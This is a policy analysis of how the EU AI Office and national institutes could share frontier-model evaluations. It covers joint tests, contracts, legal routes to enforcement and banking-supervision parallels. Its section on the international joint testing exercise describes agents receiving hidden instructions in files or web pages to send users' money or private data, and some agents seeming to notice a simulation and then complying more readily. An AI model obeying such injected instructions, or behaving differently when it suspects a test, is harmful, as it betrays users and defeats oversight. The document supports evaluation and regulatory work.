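Europe has too few specialists for every public body to run every test on every model. The AI Act allows the AI Office to evaluate models but doesn't divide the work between the Office and the national institutes, so they have to settle that themselves. Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Ahead*, an Oxford policy brief on the AI Office and the UK institute, distinguish four levels of engagement:

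- Collaboration means that staff from both bodies work on a problem together. It suits urgent work that involves little sensitive information, especially if neither body could do it alone.
- Coordination means that each body does its own work but adapts it to the other's, so that the results are compatible and neither repeats the other's work needlessly. It suits tasks where one body has special skills and the security risks are low.
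- Communication means that the bodies tell each other what they know without expecting the other to act differently. Both should benefit from the shared knowledge, and little of it should be sensitive.
- Separation means that each body works alone, because the information is secret or belongs to a company, because working together would cost more than it is worth, or because their priorities differ.

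When testing models after release, a national institute and the EU AI Office could run some tests jointly, agree on who evaluates which systems, share software, and still work alone on tests that need sensitive information or deep access to a model.

Thurnherr and colleagues require low sensitivity for every level except separation. Much of what a government wants to know about an unreleased frontier model is sensitive, so their conditions, read strictly, would place most pre-release testing under separation. But they suggest that the bodies could still align the less sensitive parts of a national security test. It therefore makes more sense to allocate parts of a test than whole tests.

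One proposal is partial specialisation, with the UK institute leading on new methods and frontier capabilities while the AI Office concentrates on standardising evaluations and fitting them into regulation. This made sense in March 2025, when the UK institute had evaluated 16 models and the AI Office none. But it would make the EU depend on a foreign institute that itself depends on developers' goodwill.

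### Applying the levels to three tests

Cybench is a public benchmark of 40 professional-level hacking exercises. Anyone can download it and run it on a released model, so the test involves no secrets and needs no legal powers. This makes it a good candidate for collaboration. The national institutes and the AI Office can agree on one way to run it, and one of them can run it for all. But developers can download the exercises too. If the exercises end up in a model's training data, deliberately or by accident, a high score may partly reflect memorization.

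A cyberattack simulation is harder to share. Testers give the model a copy of an organisation's network, known as a cyber range, and see how far it gets towards a goal such as shutting down a control system. A range is expensive to build and needs people who understand the equipment it imitates. Coordination therefore fits best, with the body that has the right range running the attack while the others use its results and test something else. If the range copies a real operator's network, the operator will want the network's weaknesses kept secret. The bodies could then share the software that runs the model and records its actions, while only one of them sees the target.

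A national agency may know from intelligence work which steps in making a biological weapon have stopped past attackers, and want to test whether a model helps with those steps. The test questions are secret because an attacker could learn from them what to work on. Thurnherr and colleagues would keep pre-release tests of this kind separate, since information could leak from every additional recipient.

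If testing and enforcement were completely separated, though, the AI Office would learn nothing. The agency could at least tell the Office that the model gives substantial help with a dangerous step, without naming the step. The Office could then run an unclassified test of the same broad ability. It would need its own evaluation anyway before it could demand stronger safeguards under Article 93.

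### What decides where a test belongs

Secrecy is the first thing to consider when assigning a test because it limits who may run it. Legal compulsion matters when a developer refuses access or offers only the public version of its model. The Commission then has to be involved, though it may appoint outside experts to do the testing. The hardest case is a classified test of a model whose developer refuses to cooperate. The national agency has the test questions but no access to the model. The Commission can demand that access, but it may not be allowed to see the questions. Either someone would have to work for both bodies, or the agency would have to wait for the model's release and test the public version.

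For less secret tests, the main question is whether a second result is worth its cost. Rerunning an automated benchmark may take days, while a full evaluation takes 72 person-weeks on the assumptions used earlier for estimating staff needs. Repetition has real value, but only if the second team can catch what the first missed. Suppose that each team has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous ability. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that both miss it is

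0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4%

If both teams use the same questions and the same methods for drawing out the model's abilities, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and the chance of missing an ability may stay close to 20%. Europe would then pay for two tests and learn little more than it would from one. The second team should therefore use different questions or methods, at least for dangers where missing an ability would be very harmful. This makes the results harder to compare, which is worth accepting for biological weapons but probably not for a public benchmark.

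Some tests need local knowledge, which is a reason to give them to member states. Testing whether a chatbot can manipulate Latvian voters requires people who speak Latvian and follow Latvian politics. The EU has 24 official languages, and even a well-staffed AI Office would struggle to cover them all. Infrastructure tests also need local knowledge. Germany's network regulator and cybersecurity office, which form the core of the German institute, should know more about German power grids than a tester in Brussels.

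### What the AI Office buys and borrows

The AI Office has outsourced much of the work of building tests. According to The EU AI Act Newsletter, it put out a tender for technical assistance worth EUR 9,080,000 in total, divided into six lots.

| Lot | Subject | Value (EUR million) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | 1.80 |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | 2.00 |
| 3 | Loss of control | 1.80 |
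| 4 | Harmful manipulation | 1.20 |
| 5 | Sociotechnical risks, such as discrimination | 1.20 |
| 6 | Software and cloud support for testing AI agents | 1.08 |

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, describes similar work for all five risks. The contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to set out how harm could occur and where the danger thresholds should lie. They build new tests, fit existing public ones into the same framework, and write a standard procedure for using them. On request, they carry out red teaming and uplift studies. Setting a threshold means deciding how much danger is acceptable, so the contractors help judge risks as well as measure them.

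FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work on Lot 1. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI, 2026) lists SecureBio, which specialises in biological threats, and SaferAI, which models AI risks, as partners in the three-year project. Three subcontractors add expertise on threats and engineering. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for red teaming on Lot 4. The consultancy Technopolis Group is handling the work on sociotechnical risks until the end of 2028 with the Dutch research organisation TNO, Algorithm Audit and others. Technopolis had already helped the Office prepare the code of practice.

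The Commission will keep the new tests private. This makes it harder for developers to train their models on the tests, but a national institute can't repeat a test unless the Commission shares it. If the Office finds a dangerous ability with a private test and the German institute finds nothing with its own, neither can easily tell whether the results differ because of the models, the questions or the testers.

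There are so few specialists that governments end up hiring the same ones. SecureBio (2026) reports that it had already won a contract for biological evaluations from the US testing centre. The EU gets a more experienced contractor as a result, but if the US and the EU both rely on SecureBio's methods, any agreement between them about a model's biological risks will be weaker evidence.

If all six contracts run for about three years, as these two do, the tender comes to roughly EUR 3 million a year, or about 4% of the UK institute's annual budget. Britain also buys in tests. DSIT, the ministry that used to run the UK institute, gave suppliers advance notice of a possible GBP 19.5 million agreement for frontier model evaluations and related research. But the UK institute has far more technical staff who can check what a contractor delivers. The AI Office has few testers and needs some of them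 for that work.

#### Help from the Joint Research Centre and ENISA

The Joint Research Centre (JRC) is the Commission's science service, so the AI Office can use its researchers without a tender. The two have published a paper on keeping evaluations proportionate, which the European Commission summarises. More samples or more advanced techniques give better insight into a risk but take more time, data, computing or access to sensitive systems. The paper treats each type of evaluation as a curve, along which a tester can choose a rough version that takes few resources or a thorough one that takes many. This could help the Office decide when a quick test is enough.

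The JRC and ENISA are also building the secure platform for testing AI in cyber defence, planned for the end of 2026. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (July 2026), participants such as public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure will bring their own model access and tools, pay their own costs and remain responsible for their methods. ENISA will combine the results and control who may use the platform.

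The platform isn't meant for checking whether models comply with the AI Act. The European Commission argues that this requires different skills and resources from finding out whether a model is useful for defence. That argument is only partly convincing, because a model that finds a security flaw in a hospital's software has shown the same ability whether the user wants to repair the flaw or exploit it. The AI Office should therefore want to see the results. The better reason for caution about using them to check compliance is that participants choose their own tools and methods, so two banks could get different results from the same model because one tested it more thoroughly.

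#### The planned EU evaluation capacity

The Commission also wants to set up an EU capacity for evaluating AI models. This capacity must cover cybersecurity and may cover other dangers, such as biological ones. The Commission notes that most leading third-party evaluators are based outside the EU. The Brussels Times reports that the Commission expects the new capacity to be operational in 2027.

Under its action plan, the Commission intends this capacity to work mainly as an external evaluator for developers, testing what their models can do and how well their safeguards hold. Under the code, developers must send the AI Office any available reports from external evaluators along with their own report on the model. The capacity could also give early warnings of new risks. It won't be able to certify that a model complies with the Act.

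This would add European testers without the Commission having to employ them all. But an evaluator that needs developers as customers has a reason to be lenient with them, as does an institute that needs their goodwill for access. Public funding would reduce this problem, especially if developers couldn't choose a more lenient evaluator elsewhere. The timetable is also ambitious, because the Commission first has to launch a call, select a winner and wait for the winner to build secure facilities. Even for the much simpler technical assistance tender, which opened in 2025, contractors only started work in early 2026.

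### Joint tests by the international network

Institutes in different countries have been trying since 2024 to agree on how to test models. Their network has carried out three joint exercises. It has since changed its name from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a pilot that the American, British and Singaporean institutes led in November 2024. They tested a single model to show that international testing could work. The next exercise, in February 2025, examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the UK led it, and Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part, according to the Australian Government's *Improving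 international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

The same nine participants ran the third exercise, on AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The results came out in July 2025, and *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise in detail. The United States did not take part, although its testing centre had written the version of Cybench that the others used.

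#### Fraud and leaks of private information

Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The participants gave two unnamed models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, along with simulated tools such as a file reader. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport, and the safe response was to refuse. Others looked harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send somebody the user's money or private data. In some tasks about leaks, the user's request was careless or unclear, and a safe agent would ask a question or leave out the sensitive part.

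Singapore ran the main tests itself and sent the recorded results to the other participants, who scored them in their own languages. Two further AI models also scored the results so that Seah and colleagues could compare AI and human scoring.

The larger model behaved safely in about 33% to 57% of tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one in about 14% to 35%. The safe rate was slightly higher in English overall, but not for both models or for every kind of task. These percentages are rough because Singapore ran each combination of model and language only once, and translation errors sometimes broke the tools. Some agents also seemed to notice they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to carry out a harmful request.

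The disagreement about scores matters more for dividing the work. One AI scorer disagreed with the human scorers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Both tended to be more lenient than people but were stricter in Mandarin Chinese. They disagreed with the human scorers most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which suggests that automated scoring can't replace people who know the language.

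Some disagreements came from plain mistakes. In one task, the AI scorers classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Other disagreements were about what counts as a failure. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it because it had partly complied, while some AI scorers passed it because it hadn't finished. People also disagreed among themselves, for instance about whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

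#### Cyberattacks

The UK led the cyber part of the International Network's third joint testing exercise. Australia, the AI Office and the UK's institute ran the tests, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. This was a step forward for the AI Office, which hadn't carried out any technical evaluations by March 2025. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) presents the Office's participation as evidence of its technical expertise.

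The three teams tested two open-source models on Cybench and on Intercode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They began with the same settings to make sure their set-ups were consistent, and gave the models ten attempts at each task. Each team then changed different settings while keeping the rest constant. The exercise therefore mainly measured how much results differ between settings rather than between teams.

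Most settings mattered less than Seah and colleagues had expected. Changing the model's instructions had no significant effect. Neither did removing one of its tools, probably because the remaining tools could do much of the same work. The choice of benchmark made by far the biggest difference.

Temperature, a setting that controls the randomness in a model's choice of words, had less predictable effects. Raising it made one model perform significantly worse but didn't affect the other, probably because the testers had restricted the second model to its more likely words, which limited how erratic it could become. Two institutes could therefore use the same temperature and still test under different conditions because of another setting that neither reported.

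### Agreements between two countries

Sharing secrets is easier with fewer partners. The UK and the United States signed an agreement on AI safety testing on 1 April 2024, and their institutes later jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release. Thurnherr and colleagues also mention joint pre-release tests by the UK with Japan and Singapore, and recommend that the AI Office join such work.

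An agreement between two governments doesn't bind developers, so joint pre-release tests depend on the developer giving both partners access. The UK can't count on that any more, since Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's institute.

In July 2026, Germany and France agreed at their joint council of ministers to strengthen their partnership on AI safety and security. Under the deal, the French institute INESIA and the new German institute will cooperate with the two countries' ministries, according to Telecompaper's *Germany and France deepen partnership on AI safety and security*. The German institute didn't start work until the end of August.

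The French and German institutes could gain a lot from cooperating. Both draw on existing authorities with expertise in cybersecurity, and both need tests in languages other than English. They could build one cyber range instead of two, and France could run the French-language tests while Germany runs the German ones. But cooperation doesn't oblige either country to rely on the other's findings. That would require mutual recognition, an agreement by which each body accepts the other's test results without repeating the tests.

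### What mutual recognition would need

Mutual recognition would save testers more time than any other arrangement. Thurnherr and colleagues list it as a possible form of collaboration between the AI Office and the UK institute but don't explain how it would work.

The body that accepts a test result has to know exactly which model was tested and which safeguards were active. Two institutes can check that their files are identical if anyone can download the model's weights, but if the model runs on the developer's servers, they depend on the developer to tell them whether anything has changed since the last test. A test without safeguards measures what the model can do, while a test of the public version measures how much of that an ordinary user can access. A regulator that confused the two could easily overestimate or underestimate the danger.

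Tools and effort have to match as well, though not in every detail. The cyber exercise suggests that some differences, such as small changes to the instructions, are harmless. But the findings may not carry over to newer models. The two models in the exercise gained almost nothing from computing budgets above one million tokens per attempt. A more capable model might benefit from a larger budget, so an agreement that fixed the budget at what was enough in 2025 could make a 2027 model look safer than it is.

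The number of attempts is a bigger problem. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, one model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others, and the other model did so on 39. If two institutes each give a model one attempt at such a task, they can get opposite results even if neither makes a mistake.

They can also report the same results very differently. Suppose that a model has a 20% chance of completing a particular attack each time it tries. An institute that reports the average success rate will give 20%. An institute that asks whether the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts will usually find that it does, because the chance is

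1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89, or 89%

Both figures are correct. The higher one is more relevant if an attacker can retry without getting caught, and the lower one if a failed attempt would expose the attacker. A regulator that received only the 20% figure might reasonably conclude that the model wasn't very dangerous.

Even with the same model, settings and number of attempts, the institutes would have to agree on scoring. In the fraud exercise, people and AI models scored the same recordings and disagreed on at least 15% of tasks in every language. If a national institute used an AI scorer and the AI Office used people, they could reach different conclusions about the same behaviour. A shared marking guide would help, but it can't cover every borderline case.

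A more realistic version of mutual recognition would cover one test at a time. The institute that ran the test would hand over the full recordings as well as the score, so the other body could rescore a random sample without running the model again. With a sample of 50, it could estimate the true rate of disagreement to within about 12 percentage points, which is enough to detect a serious problem. Singapore and its partners have already done something similar, with one team running the tests and the others scoring them.

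Each body would still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable. The UK and the EU may want different thresholds, and accepting a measurement need not commit them to accepting each other's judgement of it.

This works for fraud and most cyber tests, but it works badly for biological weapons tests because a full recording of a successful test would contain the dangerous help the model gave. An institute could let a few security-cleared colleagues from the other body read the recordings on its premises. If it can't allow that, the other body has to take the result on trust or repeat the test with its own questions.

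## How a test finding can lead to a binding decision

A developer can ignore a test result, however many institutes accept it, until the Commission turns it into a decision. In a hypothetical case, an institute in an EU country receives a new model without safeguards from its developer, under a confidentiality agreement. The testers try the model on a simulated network copied from a real electricity company's, and in 5 of 50 attempts it reaches the system that switches the power on and off. No earlier model had done this. The developer has since released the model to the public through its own servers, and the institute's testers can get round the public version's safeguards in an afternoon. Ministers can warn the grid operators immediately, but only the AI Office can open a case against the developer.

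### Routes to the AI Office

| Route | Who may start it | What they must show | Deadline for the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal report | Anyone | Nothing specific | None |
| Request to use the powers over models (Article 88(2)) | Market surveillance authority | That this is necessary and proportionate to help with its own tasks | None |
| Request for information about a model (Article 75(3)) | Market surveillance authority | That it can't finish investigating a high-risk system without the information | 30 days |
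| Request about a system the AI Office supervises (Article 75(2a)) | Market surveillance authority | Good reasons to suspect an infringement | Four months |
| Qualified alert (Article 90) | Majority of the scientific panel | Reason to suspect a concrete risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk category | Two weeks |
| Discussion in the AI Board | A member state's representative | Nothing specific | None |

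A national institute that isn't a market surveillance authority has no formal standing in any of these procedures. Like any member of the public, it can write to the AI Office and, if it is a legal person, complain about an AI system to a market surveillance authority under Article 85.

#### An informal report

The quickest route is for an institute to email its finding to the AI Office. This needs no special legal basis, because the Office can investigate systemic risks on its own initiative. According to Pralle and colleagues, a ministry spokesperson confirmed in early August 2026 that the German institute was already in contact with the Office, so its testers would probably know whom to write to. The British institute has few alternatives, because the other routes start with EU bodies or national authorities inside the EU.

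The weakness is that the AI Office doesn't have to answer. It could put the email aside because its cyber specialists are busy, and nobody outside the Office would know.

#### Requests from a market surveillance authority

The institute could take its finding to the national market surveillance authority, which may ask the Commission under Article 88(2) to use its powers over the developer. Because the authority's own tasks concern products, it would have to connect the model to a system it supervises, such as a maintenance assistant that an unrelated company has built on the model and sells to electricity companies. The authority could cite Article 79, which requires it to examine AI systems that endanger health or safety, but the Commission could still decline the request.

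Article 75(3) is narrower. It applies when an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because, despite all appropriate efforts, it couldn't get information about the underlying model. The AI Office then enforces access to that information and gives the authority whatever the Office considers relevant. This procedure doesn't change the model. The maintenance assistant might count as high-risk if it is a safety component of the grid, but the duties for high-risk systems of this kind don't apply yet.

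The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the 2026 amendments, added the request under Article 75(2a). The request covers systems that the AI Office supervises, such as the developer's own chatbot. The Office must say within four months whether it will act, and must give reasons if it won't. An authority would struggle to use the request in the grid case, though, because it has to name the rule that the chatbot's provider has broken. Helping someone attack a power grid isn't among the Act's banned practices, and the duty to control such dangers applies to the model rather than the chatbot.

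In Germany, the network regulator BNetzA and the federal cybersecurity office form the institute's core. BNetzA could send a request itself, which developers there may fear. The cybersecurity office has said that the institute isn't meant to carry out market surveillance.

#### An alert from the scientific panel

The grid case fits Article 90 of the AI Act much better. The scientific panel may send a qualified alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". European countries' grids are connected, so a model that helps attack one would probably pose such a risk. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons and name the developer's point of contact, but it doesn't have to prove an infringement.

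The Commission appointed 60 experts to the panel, according to *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026), published on 1 June. They serve for two years and can be reappointed. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025), the Commission had to hold an open call and then choose one to three nationals of each EU country and of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, if suitable people applied. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. The Commission's published list includes 11 members from elsewhere, including Yoshua Bengio from Canada. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair.

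During their term, members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban covers members' own contracts but doesn't mention their employers' contracts. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which tests models at developers' invitation. A stricter rule would exclude many of the people most likely to recognise a dangerous result. Members must also declare other interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes these declarations.

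An alert needs a simple majority of members, or 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The institute would first have to persuade at least one member to prepare it. Members may do this on their own initiative, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so a member who spent weeks on the grid alert without such a request would not be paid. If at least three members want a hearing, the chair may arrange for the institute's testers to present their evidence. But the Commission has to publish who took part and what they concluded, so a hearing is poorly suited to discussing a power grid's weak points.

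The panel can also seek information from the developer. To do so, the rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, needs the support of 20 members, a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is justified. Only the rapporteur and two contributors may see what the developer sends, so at least 28 of the 31 votes would come from members who rely on their colleagues' account of that information.

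The AI Office has two weeks after receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information first, in which case the two weeks begin when that information arrives. If it decides to act, it informs the Board, and three panel members advise on the measures. Otherwise it closes the alert. The regulation requires the Office to give reasons when it refuses a national authority's request for the panel's help, but not when it closes an alert.

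On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of models. The Commission's description of the panel, updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no alert. The panel may have sent one confidentially, since the rules don't clearly require the Commission to announce alerts.

#### Discussion in the AI Board

The institute's government could ask its representative on the AI Board to raise the finding. The Board can issue opinions on its own initiative, and it may invite the institute's experts to explain their test. The AI Office would find it hard to ignore a warning that several governments take seriously. However, the Board can't order an investigation, and raising the finding there could reveal a secret about one country's grid to officials from 27 countries. This route would work best alongside an alert, on which the Board can also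 give its opinion.

### What can stop a finding on the way

The institute's agreement with the developer may bar it from sharing results with regulators. If the institute breaks the agreement, it will probably lose access to the next model. But the agreement need not cover tests of the public version, which the institute can run as an ordinary customer within the terms of service. Its testers could repeat the attack on that version and report the result, although they might find less if the safeguards stop some attempts.

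The government may also have classified the simulated network. The institute could describe the model's abilities without sharing the network, but the AI Office would then have to rely on the institute's account of how realistic the test was.

Article 78 requires the Commission, market surveillance authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets, classified material and information whose disclosure would harm an investigation. It doesn't stop the Commission and national authorities from exchanging information or warning each other, so a market surveillance authority that has the finding can send it to the AI Office. An institute with no role under the Act can't rely on Article 78 to override its contract with the developer. Article 78 also gives the developer no guarantee that the AI Office won't use what it learns in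 a case against the company.

The AI Office might also fail to reproduce the finding. Suppose that the model really does succeed in 10% of attempts. If the Office tries only ten times, the chance that every attempt fails is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35, or 35%

With 50 attempts, the chance falls to about 0.5%. A repeat test with too few attempts could therefore clear a dangerous model. The developer might also have changed the model in the meantime, for good or bad reasons. When the AI Office investigates a chatbot, it can order the company to keep all relevant data. Articles 91 to 93 don't expressly give it this power for models, so the Office should ask for access to the tested version early.

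### What the developer can contest

Article 94 gives model developers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation. Before ordering a measure, the Commission must normally give the developer at least 10 working days to comment. It must also state its exact grounds and explain how the developer can challenge the decision. In an urgent case, the Commission may act first and hear the developer afterwards.

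In the grid case, the developer could say that the simulated network was easier to attack than a real one, or that an attacker skilled enough to use the model's help wouldn't need it. It could also argue that older models do just as well, as Anthropic argued when the US government restricted Fable 5 in June. To answer these points, the Commission needs the recordings, the settings and a comparison with other models, in addition to the institute's score of 5 out of 50.

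If the European Commission wants to impose a fine, the developer can also see the file. The Commission excludes the internal documents and correspondence of the Board, the panel and national authorities from this right. But it may disclose any information it needs to prove an infringement, and anyone who volunteers evidence accepts that the developer may see it. Technical experts hired by the developer could therefore study recordings that show how to get into a real electricity company.

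In exceptional circumstances the Commission may withhold a document from them, but this may weaken its case. In *Kadi II* (2013), a case about financial sanctions on a terrorism suspect, the Court of Justice held that judges may give evidence less weight if secrecy prevents the accused from answering it.

#### Good enough for a minister, too weak for a fine

A minister might warn electricity companies if the institute thinks there is a 60% chance that the danger is real, because a false alarm means some overtime and a missed attack could black out a city. But the Commission can't fine a company on the basis of a 60% chance. In competition cases, where the Commission has long imposed large fines, the EU courts give the company the benefit of the doubt. They also check whether the evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and includes everything relevant, as the Court of Justice explained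 in *Tetra Laval* (2005), a merger case. A court would probably apply similar standards to fines under the AI Act.

To prove an infringement, the Commission would have to show that the developer intentionally or negligently broke a rule, for instance by never assessing the risk of attacks on infrastructure. Even certainty about the model's abilities wouldn't be enough. A developer that tested carefully, reported honestly and used sensible safeguards may have done nothing illegal, even if the institute is right about the danger.

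The standard for requiring stronger safeguards is lower, but the Commission still needs its own evaluation. The institute's test can justify starting that evaluation but can't replace it, unless the Commission had appointed the institute to carry out the evaluation.

### When two bodies disagree

If the AI Office repeats the grid test and concludes that the model isn't dangerous, the AI Act has no procedure for settling the disagreement between the Office and the institute. The Commission decides, and in practice it would do nothing. The institute's government could still protect its own grid, and the institute could look for better evidence. The Commission could also reopen any fine proceedings it had closed if the risk changed significantly or if it had relied on incomplete information.

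The Commission has a harder case to make if the AI Office finds a serious danger and the national institute has found none. The developer will use the institute's result in its defence. The Commission doesn't have to follow that result, but it would have to explain to a court why its own test was better. The institute might look more neutral because it is a public body with no power to punish the company, while the Commission is seeking a fine.

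Two bodies can reach very different conclusions from the same recordings. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives the example of how OpenAI treated refusals when it tested the abilities of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. Suppose a model completes 10 of 100 tasks, refuses 40 and fails the other 50. The institute could report a success rate of 10%, while the AI Office, using OpenAI's rule, could report 50%. OpenAI's rule is sensible if the main fear is missing a dangerous ability, but it could exaggerate a developer's guilt in a case about a fine.

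Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points where such choices arise, so developers have to show what they chose at each. Public testers could fill in the same list. The institute and the Office would then quickly see whether they disagree about what the model did or how to count it.

### Trying four remedies on the grid case

#### Sharing only general findings

Under the rule that Pralle and colleagues suggest for the German regulators, the institute would report that at least one frontier model now gives serious help with attacks on power grids, without naming it. If the institute applied this rule to the AI Office as well, the Office could ask all the large developers whether they had tested for this. It could also test the leading models itself. On the earlier assumptions about staffing, one risk area takes three specialists six weeks:

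3 × 6 = 18 person-weeks per model

If five models were plausible candidates, the Office would need 90 person-weeks instead of 18. The rule keeps the developer's trust but takes up the time of the Office's very few specialists.

#### A duty to report severe findings

A law could require the institute to name the model whenever a result exceeds a severity threshold. Developers would know in advance what the institute would pass on, and findings below the threshold would stay confidential. National law could impose this duty on an institute in the EU, but the EU couldn't impose it on the British one.

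A simple numerical threshold would work badly. If the law required a report when a model succeeded in at least 5 of 50 attempts, a model with a true success rate of 10% would reach the threshold only about 57% of the time. An institute worried about triggering a report could also stop testing before the fifth success. A better rule would define the threshold in words, such as serious help with an attack on essential services, and require senior testers to record why a finding does or doesn't meet it.

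#### Consent in the access agreement

The developer could agree in advance that the institute may report severe findings to the AI Office. Companies that signed the code of practice already send the Office external evaluators' reports, so a careful developer would give up less than it might seem. The agreement could give the developer, say, five working days to report a finding, and let the institute report it if the developer hadn't by then. Security researchers similarly often give software companies time to fix a flaw before disclosing it.

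Consent would remove the contractual obstacle in the grid case, but not the problem of the classified network. A developer with something to hide could also refuse to sign, and the institute would then have to test the model on the developer's terms or not test it before release.

#### A repeat test by the AI Office

The institute could choose to tell the AI Office only which model worries it and what kind of attack to test for. The Office would then use its own powers to get access to the model and build its case on its own recordings, so it wouldn't need the classified network or the institute's confidential papers. Its test could also serve as the evaluation that the Commission needs before requiring stronger safeguards. The Commission could appoint members of the scientific panel to run the test, though a developer might object to a tester who had already voted for the alert.

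Repeating the test solves the most problems, but it is slow. The process takes two weeks to decide on an alert, six weeks for testing and two weeks for the developer's comments, a total of ten weeks plus any delay in getting access. The model stays on sale during that time unless the Commission has enough evidence of an infringement to impose an interim measure. Even the short tip could breach the confidentiality agreement, so the repeat test works best together with consent or a duty to report.

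#### The price of a fixed route

Wählisch argues that without a formal route from evaluation to action, Germany's institute could produce impressive research "that leads to zero changes". He wants the institute to track whether its tests led a company to alter a model or helped an authority prevent an incident. "Zero changes" is probably too pessimistic, since developers sometimes fix flaws that testers show them. But in the grid case, a fix would depend on the developer's goodwill, and the people at risk from a blackout would have no say in whether it was made.

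If an institute automatically passed every finding to the regulator, some developers would probably stop sharing their models with it. This is the usual objection, though the British institute lost access to Mythos 5.1 without any such rule. The objection is much weaker after release, when the institute can test the public version without the developer's cooperation. A government could require its institute to report severe findings about released models and leave those about unreleased models to the access agreement. The developer would then have an incentive to fix the grid problem before release.

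## How banking, medicines, nuclear and data protection authorities divide the same work

Long before AI model testing began, European governments had made different arrangements for who examines large banks, new medicines, nuclear sites and companies' use of personal data, and who acts on the results.

| Field | Who holds the experts | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large banks | Mostly national supervisors, with some at the European Central Bank | European Central Bank | Banks pay the central bank's costs; national authorities pay their own staff |
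| New medicines | National medicines agencies | Commission, after a joint committee's opinion | Companies, through fees |
| Nuclear material | Euratom and the International Atomic Energy Agency | Each body for itself | Each body's own budget, with shared equipment costs |
| Personal data across borders | National data protection authorities | Usually one lead authority | Mainly national budgets |
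| Very large online platforms | Commission | Commission | Platforms, through a fee |

### Banking

The European Central Bank (ECB) took over supervision of the euro area's most important banks in November 2014, under Regulation 1024/2013. During the financial crisis, problems in one country's banks had spread to other countries before national supervisors dealt with them. According to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks’ credit risk needs improvement* (2023), the ECB directly supervised 110 banks, which held almost 82% of banking assets in the countries covered. National authorities supervise the smaller banks, and PwC Legal counted 1,912 of these in 2024.

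For each large bank, the ECB sets up a joint supervisory team of its own staff and staff from national authorities. The European Court of Auditors' *Single Supervisory Mechanism* (2016) reports that teams for the largest and most complex banks averaged the equivalent of 43.6 full-time staff, about a quarter of them from the ECB. Teams for the group of banks at the bottom of the ECB's scale averaged 4.8. These figures are about ten years old.

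The ECB appoints a coordinator to lead each team. If the team wants an inspection, it asks for one in its annual plan. A head of mission then leads the inspection at the bank, writes a draft report and lets the bank comment on it. The coordinator uses the findings to write recommendations or draft a binding decision. Binding decisions go to the ECB's Supervisory Board and then its Governing Council, which can stop them by objecting.

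The head of mission alone signs off an ECB inspection report. The ECB's central inspection division may ask for substantive changes, but the head may refuse, and the division must record the refusal. This protects the findings from interference by the people who will act on them, without requiring a separate institution. The AI Office could use a similar rule for its own testers, though it wouldn't reassure a developer that objects to the Office having the information at all.

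#### The missing staff

The ECB originally aimed for three national posts for every post of its own. It had about 403 people in the teams in November 2014, so the national authorities should have contributed

3 × 403 = 1,209 posts

By May 2015 they had offered about 830, or 31% fewer. By March 2016 the ECB had added 52 posts of its own, filling only about a seventh of the gap.

The European Central Bank couldn't order national banking authorities to send more staff. In September 2015 the chair of its Supervisory Board asked 12 authorities for additional people. Six promised all the staff requested, and the others eventually agreed to provide some. Several national representatives denied ever committing to a number and said they had only answered a survey about how many people they had.

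The ECB also had little control over which staff the national authorities sent. It could reject a candidate, but the 12 authorities that answered the auditors' questionnaire said it had never rejected one of theirs. Team members followed the coordinator's instructions for joint work, while their national managers decided their careers. Only a third of the authorities that replied took the ECB's feedback into account in staff appraisals.

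In *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024) call officials "double-tasked" when they work in a national body and also take part in EU administration. They expect these officials to connect the two levels. The banking audit, however, found that people with two managers may prioritise work for the manager who promotes them.

Most teams for the largest banks also drew at least 70% of their members from the bank's home country. The ECB's guide said coordinators should generally come from elsewhere, but 18 of 123 came from the bank's home country. A supervisor from the bank's own country knows its law and language, but may be more reluctant to damage a national champion.

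Inspections depended on national authorities even more. Inspectors carried out 235 inspections in the first ten months of 2015. The ECB's central division led 29 of them, and national staff made up 92% of the inspectors. The teams had requested 576 inspections for the year, but the ECB approved only 250, partly because it lacked inspectors. In an early survey, only three national authorities could supply all the skills inspections required.

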